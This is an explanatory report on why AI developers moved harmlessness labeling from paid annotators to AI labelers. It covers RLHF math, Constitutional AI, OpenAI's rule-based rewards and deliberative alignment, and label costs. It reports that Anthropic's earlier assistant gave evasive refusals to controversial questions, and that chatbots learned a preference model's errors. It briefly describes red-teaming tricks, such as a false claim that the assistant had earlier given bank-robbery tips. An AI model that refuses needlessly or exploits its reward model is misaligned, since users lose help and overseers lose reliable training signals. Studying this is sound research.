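# Why developers moved harmlessness labeling from human annotators to AI

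## How human harmlessness labels were collected and what replaced them

A harmlessness label records a judgment about something a chatbot has written. The labeler either picks the less harmful of two answers to the same prompt or decides whether a single answer is harmful. A language model trained only to be helpful will also help with harmful requests, such as how to commit a burglary. Developers need large numbers of harmlessness labels to train this behavior out of it.

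Until 2022, paid annotators made most harmlessness judgments. In December of that year, the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model makes these judgments using a short list of written principles. To assess the reasons for that change, we first need to know what the annotators did and which part of their work the model replaced.

### From a label to a trained chatbot

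Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments to shape a chatbot's behavior. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's version, which had three steps. First, people wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to give answers like those people had ranked highly. Anthropic dropped the written examples and relied on comparisons between answers.

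Suppose someone asks a model how to read a partner's private messages without being caught. The model produces two answers: instructions, and a refusal with an explanation. An annotator marks the refusal as less harmful, and that judgment is the label. The developer stores the prompt $x$, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$, and collects tens of thousands more of these comparisons.

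Next the developer fits a preference model (many papers call it a reward model) to the collection. This is a language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and an answer. No annotator ever supplied such a number. It has to come out of the choices, and Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, derives it from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. That model gives every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and assumes that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns the fraction into a function of the difference between two scores:

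$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

Training then looks for the scores under which the annotators' actual choices were as probable as possible. That amounts to making the following loss small, on average, over all the labels:

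$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

As an invented example, suppose the preference model gives 2.0 to the answer that declines, which the annotator chose, and 0.5 to the one with instructions. The difference is 1.5, so the probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The slope of the loss would also be steeper (0.82 against 0.18), so training adjusts the scores about four and a half times as strongly for a pair in the wrong order as for the same pair in the right order.

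The last step trains the chatbot itself. It writes an answer to a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and the training algorithm uses the score as a reward, making high-scoring answers more likely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper that describes Anthropic's human labels, subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

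$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

No annotator took part in this last step. The chatbot practiced on 137,000 prompts from the human dataset and 369,000 written by a language model, and the preference model scored its responses. So even in the RLHF of early 2022, the chatbot learned from a model's predictions of human judgment, which could be wrong. To test how reliable these predictions were, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then trained a chatbot against one and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model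 used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the chatbot was learning the training preference model's mistakes.

### How Anthropic gathered its human labels

Anthropic recruited annotators in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Upwork, where it paid by the hour. Spot checks had found noticeably worse data from a wider, international pool. Early on, about 20 people produced around 80% of the material, and the researchers read these workers' conversations to decide whom to keep. They assessed how varied and sophisticated the writing was but did not check the labels, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. This left around 30 regulars, with whom the team talked daily on Slack. The team gave mainly harmlessness work to a second, less regular group from Mechanical Turk.

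That work was red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output to find and fix its faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a red team of 324 people, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, while Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Here too a minority did most of the work, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 identified as white, nearly two thirds had a college degree, and none was under 25.

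Bai and colleagues warned annotators about upsetting content, then asked them to provoke the AI into saying "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things." In each session, the annotator wrote a line about the planned attack, then opened a conversation on a single topic of their choice. The researchers asked for creativity and discouraged plain profanity. They also sent their regular annotators a list of tricks, such as pretending that the assistant had given useful tips on bank robbery the day before and asking for more, or giving it a list of curse words and asking what came next.

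At every turn the model returned two answers, and the annotator picked the *more* harmful one. To get a harmlessness label, the developer reverses this choice, so the other answer becomes $y_w$. Anthropic asked for the more harmful answer because it wanted people to be able to trick the models fully, and because some workers in early trials got confused when they had to provoke harmful answers but choose the less harmful one. But the conversation continued from the chosen answer, so each exchange started from a more harmful point than the last. The resulting data had plenty of examples of what a model should avoid, but very little about what a good reply to a hostile question looks like several turns into a conversation. The team came to regret this approach and advised other developers to have people choose the better answer.

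The researchers did not define "harmful" for the annotators because they considered the concept too subjective, and they relied on the variety of views among them. Annotators could also mark how strong each preference was. The team discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

At the end of each conversation, the annotator rated how well the attack had worked on a scale from 0 to 4. This rating covered the whole conversation and did not affect the comparisons.

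Anthropic collected about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from its first model. Another 2,000 came from a tougher setup, in which the model typically wrote 16 answers and annotators saw only the ones that an early preference model scored best. A final round, with chatbots that had already been through RLHF, added no harmlessness comparisons. People made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in separate, friendlier conversations, so harmlessness labels were a little over a quarter of the total.

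### Labels for filters, and content moderation

Reporting on the people behind chatbots has often concerned a different task. Time's January 2023 investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, was about labeling for a toxicity filter. According to Time, OpenAI took the idea from social media companies such as Facebook. An AI given labeled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse learns to detect them. Gizmodo reported that the detector screens ChatGPT's output before users see it and helps remove toxic passages from the chatbot's training data.

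A filter label classifies a passage of text. It is used to train a detector that works alongside the chatbot, and it affects the chatbot's own behavior only indirectly, through the cleaned-up data. A preference label compares two answers to the same prompt and is used to train a preference model, which changes how the chatbot replies. In content moderation, people review what users have posted on a platform and make decisions about the posts themselves. All three jobs can involve reading vile material for hours, but they differ in what people read, how much of it they can choose, and how their judgments are used, so a report on one is only indirect evidence about another. Constitutional AI replaced people in making preference labels.

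The distinction between harmlessness labeling and filtering is less clear when the labels are for single answers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that asks an AI judge to answer yes or no to whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives careless advice on important matters. A filter answers a similar question, except that the judge sees the conversation and rates a chatbot's reply to it.

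### The AI labeler in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept most of the RLHF process but changed who makes the harmlessness comparison. The method has two stages, and the first involves no labels. A model trained only to be helpful answers a hostile prompt, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. It then follows one written instruction to criticize its answer and another to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The researchers ran this loop four times per prompt and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, with some ordinary helpful ones mixed in. The resulting chatbot already behaved fairly well and became the starting point for the second stage.

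In the second stage, this chatbot writes two answers to each hostile prompt. A separate language model, the AI labeler, then receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one written principle, and the two answers marked (A) and (B). The question ends with "The answer is:" and comes after a few solved examples in the same format. Under one principle, the labeler picks the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. The preference model's scores were more robust with this method than with a single principle for all the labels.

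The labeler is a language model, which assigns probabilities to the text that might come next, so the researchers could get a label without having it write anything. They took its probabilities for (A) and (B) and rescaled them to add up to one. If the model gives (A) a probability of 0.30 and (B) 0.10, with the rest spread over other continuations, the label is 0.75 for (A) and 0.25 for (B). This is called a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that (A) was more probable.

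Soft labels need a slightly more general loss. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of the same approach, use cross-entropy. With $q$ for the labeler's probability that (A) is better, and $\Delta$ for the preference model's score for (A) minus its score for (B), it is:

$$L = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - q) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Setting $q$ to 1 gives back the earlier formula, in which the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. With $q = 0.75$, the loss is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75$, a gap of about 1.1, and rises if the preference model makes the gap any wider. The soft label therefore carries information about how much better one answer is. In *Constitutional AI*, soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. The researchers attributed this to the labeler's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers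 to which it gave 75% were right about 75% of the time.

In a variant of the method, the labeler reasons before it answers. The researchers used the helpful chatbot instead of a plain language model, since it writes better arguments, and prompted it to think step by step. The written reasoning usually ends by stating which option is better, which pushes the probability of that option close to 1, so the soft label is effectively a hard one. Chatbots trained on these labels drifted toward extreme answers. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60% before they reached the preference model. Clamping them to between 20% and 80% had helped a little, and the tighter range helped more.

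Clamping sharply reduces the gap between the two scores that the preference model is trained to produce. An unclamped label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 4.6, and a label of 0.60 to a gap of 0.4. Verdicts of 0.99 and 0.70 become the same label after clamping, so the preference model learns which answer the reasoning favored but almost nothing about how strongly.

Lee and colleagues guarded against position bias, an AI labeler's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. They gave the labeler every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two results.

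The rest of the procedure is the same as with human labels. The developer trains a preference model on the labels, then trains the chatbot using that model's scores as the reward. When an AI provides the labels, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

### What the AI labeler replaced

The Constitutional AI paper claims to replace RLHF only partially, and its figures show which work people still did and which the AI took over. Summaries of the paper sometimes give the impression that people were no longer involved.

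| Ingredient | From people | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness comparisons | none | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | none |
| Hostile prompts for both stages | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | none | 491,142 hostile, 474,300 ordinary |
| Written principles | 16 | none |
| Comparisons in the final tests | 10,274 for helpfulness, 8,135 for harmlessness | none |

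An AI labeler replaced the human annotators for harmlessness. It made one comparison for each of the 182,831 hostile prompts, about four times as many as Anthropic's annotators had made for the April paper. One preference model learned from both these comparisons and human judgments of helpfulness, and its score was used to train the chatbot.

Red teamers wrote 42,496 of the hostile prompts, close to a quarter of the total, and a language model that had been shown examples generated the rest. Anthropic still used people's prompts for training, but it no longer needed people to judge which of two replies was more harmful.

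Human judgment also played an indirect role, because the helpful model that criticized and rewrote answers in the first stage, and served as the labeler in the reasoning variant, had been trained with RLHF on human helpfulness labels. For the final tests, workers from Surge AI held conversations with pairs of models and chose between their replies. Anthropic computed its published ratings of 24 model versions from those choices. As an additional check, *Constitutional AI* reports scores from a model trained to predict the red teamers' ratings from 0 to 4. The evidence that AI labels worked therefore depends on human labels, though far fewer than training would have required.

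### Scoring answers without a preference model

RLHF and the original form of RLAIF share a weakness. The preference model learns from answers the chatbot gave at the start of training. The chatbot's answers change as training continues, so the preference model becomes outdated and has to score answers unlike any it has seen. Bai, Jones and colleagues had dealt with this by collecting new human comparisons and retraining roughly every week for about five weeks, but only for helpfulness.

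Lee and colleagues proposed to leave the preference model out. In their method, direct RLAIF, the AI labeler scores each answer while the chatbot is training. The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10. As with (A) and (B), the researchers look at the probability of every possible rating and do not simply take the likeliest. The score is the average weighted by those probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

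If the labeler assigns a probability of 0.3 to a rating of 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the score is 7.9. Rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, this gives a reward of about 0.53. This method uses no dataset of comparisons, and nothing has to be retrained when the chatbot changes, because a general-purpose labeler doesn't depend on the chatbot's early answers.

Direct scoring requires running the labeler on every answer during training. The original form of RLAIF runs it once over a fixed dataset, which makes a very large labeler practical. For the direct method, Lee and colleagues switched to the smallest model in their experiments to save computing power. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the direct method's output to that of ordinary RLAIF with a labeler of the same size 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, they preferred it 66% of the time to the output of the untrained starting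 model, which had acted as its own labeler. Lee and colleagues used the older method, with a preference model, for their harmlessness experiment, so the case for scoring harm directly relies on analogy with the other two tasks.

Lambert reports that developers now seldom read off the probabilities of (A) and (B), and more often let the labeler explain its reasoning before stating a choice. They have also begun to train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt, using an AI judge's score against the list as the reward. This resembles direct RLAIF. Lambert also reports that AI preference labels perform comparably to human ones in academic studies, but that the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Anthropic still pays for them, and the system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation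 and adversarial testing as jobs for crowd workers.

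## Which developers made the change and the reasons they gave

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published reasons for having a language model judge harmful answers. These include cost, speed, control over a model's behavior and the difficulty of supervising increasingly capable systems. Sparing workers from reading disturbing text, a reason outsiders often give, barely appears in the papers on chatbot training, although OpenAI did give it for the related job of content moderation.

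### Written rules with human raters

Developers used written rules before they used AI labelers. In September 2022, three months before Anthropic's paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Anthropic had left "harmful" undefined for its annotators, but DeepMind's researchers wrote 23 short rules for good dialogue, including bans on making threatening statements and on claiming to have feelings. A rater saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had. The team trained a reward model on these judgments and combined its score with the scores of models trained on raters' preferences.

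The Sparrow researchers split harm into rules because narrow questions produced more targeted judgments and more efficient reward models. They still used human raters, so a wish for explicit rules can't by itself explain the move to AI labelers. Even after a tutorial and comprehension checks, raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and some of the requirements remained ambiguous.

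### Anthropic's stated motives

Anthropic's researchers published *Constitutional AI* on December 15, 2022, and listed four motives in the introduction. They wanted to study how AI could help people supervise other AI, to get rid of evasive answers, and to make the principles behind a model's behavior easier to see. They also wanted to be able to change the training objective without collecting new human labels each time.

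The researchers called the use of AI to supervise AI "scaling supervision" and gave two reasons for it. The first was efficiency, since people could provide a small amount of careful oversight instead of many quick judgments. The second was that AI systems already outperformed people at some tasks, and the researchers wanted a form of oversight that could improve along with the systems it was meant to check. They acknowledged that this works only if the supervising model keeps to its developers' goals.

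The complaint about evasive answers was based on Anthropic's earlier assistant, which often refused controversial questions and could keep deflecting for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The researchers attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful prompts. But in the final tests of the new models, they told crowdworkers to prefer refusals that included an explanation, so better instructions might have fixed part of the problem without replacing human labels.

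They argued that a short list of principles is more transparent than tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can read and summarize. Near the end of the paper, they named robustness as a further "major motivation." They hoped to train models against automated attacks on a large scale until red teaming hardly worked on them. Training an evasive assistant this intensively would have produced a model that simply refused to help.

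The *Constitutional AI* researchers left out human harmlessness labels altogether partly to show that their technique worked. They noted that they could have mixed human and AI labels instead. The paper is therefore good evidence that Anthropic could train a model without human harmlessness labels, but weak evidence that the company stopped collecting them.

The researchers did not list relief for workers among their motives. They mentioned it only in a closing discussion of the method's wider effects, where they wrote that developers might no longer need large numbers of red teamers to do the "rather unsavory work" of provoking harmful output. Those red teamers write attacks, whereas AI labels took over only the comparing of replies. The researchers presented the relief as a benefit to weigh against the danger that developers using less human feedback might release models no person had thoroughly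 tested.

### The Kenyan report and the order of events

*Constitutional AI* came out almost five weeks before the best-known report of traumatized labelers, Time's January 18, 2023 investigation of Kenyan workers who labeled text for OpenAI. Time's report therefore can't have prompted Anthropic's research, though the popular account is that such reports pushed developers toward AI. It also concerned another company and another task, labeling for a toxicity filter.

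People in the field knew that labeling could harm annotators before AI took over any of the work. In early 2022, Anthropic's researchers warned their annotators about upsetting content. In the Sparrow paper, Glaese and colleagues noted that some of their rules could expose annotators to psychological harm, citing studies from 2018 and 2021. Concern for workers may therefore have influenced developers' decisions even if they did not list it as a motive.

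Developers could also respond to the harm without automating the labeling. DeepMind let raters skip distressing tasks and kept using human raters. OpenAI similarly treated annotators' distress as a matter of working conditions. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document released with the model in March 2023, two months after the Time report, OpenAI described mandated breaks and blurred material for annotators who handled sensitive content. It gave other reasons in the same document for introducing an AI judge.

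### OpenAI's classifier for GPT-4

OpenAI still shaped GPT-4 mainly with RLHF and told its contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. According to OpenAI, this made the model safer but brittle, and it misbehaved on prompts where the instructions to labelers had been too vague. An early version had also begun refusing innocuous requests.

To control refusals more finely, OpenAI added what the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls a rule-based reward model, which was GPT-4 itself prompted to act as a classifier. It received an answer, usually with the prompt that had led to it, and a multiple-choice rubric written by people. One rubric had GPT-4 classify the answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as an evasive one), disallowed content, or a safe answer that did not refuse. OpenAI could then reward the model being trained for refusing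 prompts known to request harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

OpenAI was using AI judgments about harm to train a major commercial chatbot within three months of Anthropic's paper. These judgments supplemented human rankings, and OpenAI also collected new rankings from labelers who tried to get around the model's safety training. The company described the technique as related to the work of Glaese and colleagues on Sparrow. It resembles Sparrow's use of rules, but with a language model replacing the human rater.

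The Time report may not have influenced this decision either. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release since August 2022, so work on the classifier could have begun well before January.

### Where worker welfare became a stated reason

In August 2023 OpenAI named workers' well-being as a reason for automation. Its *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) recommends GPT-4 to online platforms that need to review what their users post. Policy experts first label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. Where the two disagree, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the policy and rewrite it. They repeat this process until they are satisfied.

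In its post, OpenAI claimed three benefits: more consistent labels, faster policy revisions, and less mental strain on moderators, who can suffer emotional exhaustion and stress from constant exposure to offensive material. The post was about moderating users' content, so it is only indirect evidence of why the company used AI judges to train its own chatbot. It does show that OpenAI was willing to make the welfare argument publicly seven months after the Time report, which could have influenced that argument.

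Accounts of OpenAI's reasons differed in emphasis. VentureBeat's *OpenAI promotes GPT-4 as a way to reduce burden* put relief for moderators in its headline. In Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, Lilian Weng, one of the researchers behind the system, stressed speed and added that a company would not need to recruit a large group of moderators. This saving in labor is close to a cost argument, though OpenAI's post did not list cost among its three benefits. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* gave a commercial explanation, that OpenAI wanted to sell its technology as a way to save labor and money. OpenAI's post did invite anyone with access to its paid programming interface to build such a system.

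Semafor reported that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

### Google's case from expense

Lee and colleagues at Google, whose study first appeared in 2023 and was published at a conference in 2024, gave the clearest economic reason. They said that good preference labels are expensive to gather, and they saw dependence on such labels as an obstacle to using RLHF on a large scale. They estimated that AI labels were cheaper, and the labels were also quicker to collect.

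The researchers also had a scientific motive. Anthropic had shown that a model trained partly on AI labels could work, but the researchers thought it had not directly compared human and AI feedback, so it was unclear whether one could replace the other. For the harmlessness part of their comparison, they took human labels from Anthropic's published dataset and AI labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. They also tried combining the two kinds of feedback and saw no improvement over human feedback alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might help.

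### Rules too detailed for annotators

By 2024 OpenAI had developed its GPT-4 classifier into a more elaborate method. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote that human safety data is expensive, slow to collect and outdated whenever a company revises its safety guidelines. They also argued that the desired behavior is hard to convey to annotators, who fall back on their personal biases when instructions are incomplete. In one of their experiments, some annotators favored replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which users in other countries could not have used. Correcting such a preference can require relabeling the data.

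Mu and colleagues considered what it takes to write better instructions for annotators. Researchers have to define a good answer, specify how many points to deduct for each fault, and be precise enough that different annotators reach the same verdict. They usually have to add examples too. The team pointed out that the finished document is just what a language model needs as a prompt. A developer that has spelled out its policy this fully no longer wants much independent judgment from annotators, so it has less reason to pay for them.

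Their method breaks a policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language." A grader model estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the estimates are added to the score of a preference model that knows only about helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p, c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p, c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \phi_i(p, c)$$

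Here $p$ is the prompt and $c$ is the answer. $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score, each $\phi_i$ is a feature, such as the probability of a proposition, and $w_i$ is its weight. For example, suppose a refusal has a helpfulness score of 1.2. The grader gives a 0.8 probability that it contains an apology, with a weight of 0.5, and a 0.9 probability that it contains judgmental language, with a weight of −2. The total is 1.2 + 0.4 − 1.8, or −0.2. A politer refusal with a 0.1 probability of judgmental language and the same other values would score 1.4.

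The team set the weights using synthetic answers it had generated to be good or bad in known ways, so nobody had to rank them. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons. For safety, the researchers themselves labeled 518 answers and used them to adjust the grader's prompts by hand. By their count, Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

The method needs a capable grader. On the hand-labeled set, the smallest model the team tried judged propositions correctly 44% of the time on average, and the largest 94%. This helps explain why developers did not make the change sooner. They had long had reasons to want cheaper and quicker labels, but a weak language model could not have supplied usable ones.

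Mu and colleagues also criticized Constitutional AI because a principle that asks for the less harmful response leaves the labeler to decide what harm is. They wanted much tighter control over which requests a model refuses and in what style. Anthropic and OpenAI thus replaced annotators for somewhat different purposes. Anthropic was testing how little human input would be enough, while OpenAI wanted the model to follow a detailed policy exactly.

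OpenAI stated in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4's launch and planned to use them in future models. It considered human feedback inefficient for routine and repetitive judgments but still useful for qualities that are hard to put into rules, such as an answer's overall coherence.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI went further in December 2024 with the training method for its o-series, models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Deliberative Alignment* that safety training that depends on human labels can't keep pace as models become more capable, because fewer people are qualified to label their output. OpenAI's earlier explanations had not included this reason.

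This argument is stronger for harms that take expertise to recognize. Few people can tell whether a detailed answer about virology would help someone make a weapon, but almost anyone can recognize advice on shoplifting, so the supply of competent annotators for it isn't shrinking.

Guan and colleagues had a second objection, which applies to labels from any source. A model trained on labeled examples has to work out the underlying standards from them, which takes a lot of data and can fail in unfamiliar situations. The objection also covers Constitutional AI, which used its written principles only to produce labels and did not show them to the chatbot during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents its method as a way to teach the model the text of the rules directly.

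The researchers gave a model with no safety training a set of prompts along with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and told it to cite the policy as it reasoned. A second model, the judge, also had the policy and scored each result several times. The researchers kept the lowest score because a single reading might miss a fault. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the first model on the best results, so that it learned to recall the rules unaided. In a later reinforcement learning stage, used for o1 and o3-mini, the judge supplied rewards. At that stage the judge received only the answers, because the researchers did not want to reward deceptive reasoning.

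No person labeled the model's answers for this procedure, but human judgments still influenced it indirectly. Many prompts included extra information from people and AI, such as whether the ideal response was to refuse or to comply. The researchers told the judge that "another AI determined" this information, even when a person had supplied it, and asked the judge to explain whether it agreed. They wanted the judge to consider the information without relying on it too heavily, since some of it was wrong. They planned to reserve human expertise for evaluating the trained models.

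### How far the change has gone

Neither company has given up human feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), published two months after the deliberative alignment paper, lists RLHF among the model's training methods, along with unspecified "new supervision techniques." GPT-4.5 was not an o-series model, so OpenAI was using different mixtures of human and AI judgment to train different product lines.

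Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model was trained on data that included text generated by other models, then trained further to bring its behavior into line with the company's published constitution. Crowd workers still select preferred answers, which could mean comparing them for harmlessness, helpfulness or both. The card doesn't specify what share of Anthropic's harmlessness labels still comes from people rather than AI. Information on the company's other 2026 models is no more detailed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed.

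The evidence for adoption is therefore strongest for OpenAI, which has named the products it trained with AI judges. For Anthropic, the evidence is a detailed experiment from 2022 and a list of tasks that people still do as of 2026. The study by Lee and colleagues was a research comparison and does not establish how Google labels harm when training its Gemini models. The practices of these companies also do not establish what Meta does, or what the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do.

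## What a label costs and how fast rules can be changed

Cost is the easiest of the developers' reasons to check, because both kinds of label have a market price. Lee and colleagues at Google calculated from 2023 prices that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. Speed is a separate reason, because a developer that rewrites its rules has to wait for new labels however little they cost.

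### Google's estimate

Companies that rent out language models charge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than the average word, and charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. In 2023 OpenAI's price for GPT-4 was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. The Google team's labeling prompts averaged 830 tokens, and the labeler wrote about 61 tokens of reasoning before it chose. It judged each pair twice to offset position bias. The price of one label was therefore:

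$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1{,}000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1{,}000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

For the human price, the researchers used the rates of Google Cloud's annotation service. It charged between $90 and $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 a unit. The annotator had to read a document and two candidate summaries, 304 words in all:

$$304 \times \frac{\$0.11}{50} \approx \$0.67$$

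Half of the AI price is for the second judgment. Much of the rest is for instructions, which the labeler has to process again with every pair. At the usual rate of about four tokens to three words, the 304 words of instructions come to roughly 400 tokens, about half of each 830-token prompt. A human annotator studies the instructions once, and the human figure doesn't include that time.

This calculation used Reddit posts and their summaries. Hostile conversations differ in length, and people may want more money to read them. On the Kenyan project that Time investigated, the most junior labelers received a bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, on top of a basic salary of $170. Lee and colleagues acknowledged leaving out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up an AI labeler. They also based the AI price on GPT-4, although their own labels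 came from PaLM 2.

Spending more on the AI labeler did not necessarily improve its labels. In one test, the researchers had it reason through each pair 16 times and averaged the verdicts. At GPT-4's prices, that would raise the cost to about $0.91 per label, more than a human label costs. The labeler's agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its reasoning.

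### What the saving was worth to a large laboratory

The AI labeler in *Constitutional AI* made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. At Google's two prices, these would have cost about $11,000 with AI labeling and $122,000 with human labeling. These figures only indicate the scale, because Anthropic used its own models and GPT-4 was not yet on sale.

A saving of $111,000 is very little money for a large laboratory. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. At that rate, the saving would cover a little over two hours of computing. The experiments took place in 2022, when the company was smaller, but even if it spent only a tenth as much that year, the saving would have covered about one day.

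Anthropic also had about 44,000 human harmlessness comparisons that it had paid for earlier in 2022, and it left them out of the new method's training data. A company that mainly wanted to save money would have had no reason to leave them out. Cost alone is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's choice. It is a better explanation for a university group or a small company, which might be able to afford $11,000 but not $122,000.

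### Two other prices for human labels

OpenAI's Kenyan contracts provide a check on the $0.67 figure. OpenAI paid the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour, or $112.50 for a nine-hour shift. Three workers told Time that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages per shift, while Sama said it was 70. A label therefore cost OpenAI $0.45 at 250 passages per shift, $0.75 at 150 and $1.61 at 70.

These labels were for a toxicity filter, so each covered a single passage rather than a pair of answers. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. At Google Cloud's rate, reading one would have cost between $0.22 and about $2.20, so the two sources are consistent.

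Most of the $12.50 did not go to the person reading. Sama said it also covered infrastructure, quality checkers and team leaders. The lowest-paid workers took home about $1.32 an hour, or just under 5 cents a passage at the fastest pace, slightly less than Google's estimate for a GPT-4 label. Very low wages did not make human labels cheap for the customer, who also paid for the workers to be recruited, supervised and checked.

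In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent found a much wider gap between human and AI prices. They collected nine answers to each prompt, which makes 36 possible pairs. Labeling one prompt cost 0.32 yuan with GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model than GPT-4. They put the human cost at about 150 yuan, roughly 470 times as much. They also gave a human price of 6.3 yuan per pair, which doesn't quite match, since 36 pairs would then cost 227 yuan. On either figure, the AI was hundreds of times cheaper. Part of the difference comes from having three people label every pair to guard against individual error, which tripled the human cost.

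The cheap labels were often wrong. When the Tencent team checked samples against human judgment, the AI labeler was right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, the last no better than chance. After training on these labels, the chatbot won more side-by-side comparisons, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. A more careful procedure, which checked final answers against known solutions before comparing the reasoning, raised the labeler's overall accuracy from 59% to 68%. With those labels, satisfaction rose by 2.08% instead of falling. The procedure cost 0.35 yuan per prompt, only a tenth more than the simpler one.

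Those accuracy figures are for helpfulness. The team switched to GPT-4 to judge whether answers were harmful, so the 0.32 yuan is not the price of those judgments.

### AI labels at 2026 prices

AI model prices have changed a lot since Google's estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and keeps Sol at its predecessor's price. Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* gives that price as $2 and $10. The smallest model in the range, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models*. The table applies these prices to Google's calculation, with the same token counts and two judgments per pair.

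| Labeler | Price per million tokens, read / written | One label | 182,831 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 2023 | – | 67 cents | $122,000 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $30 / $60 | 6 cents | $11,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 1.8 cents | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.45 cents | $830 |
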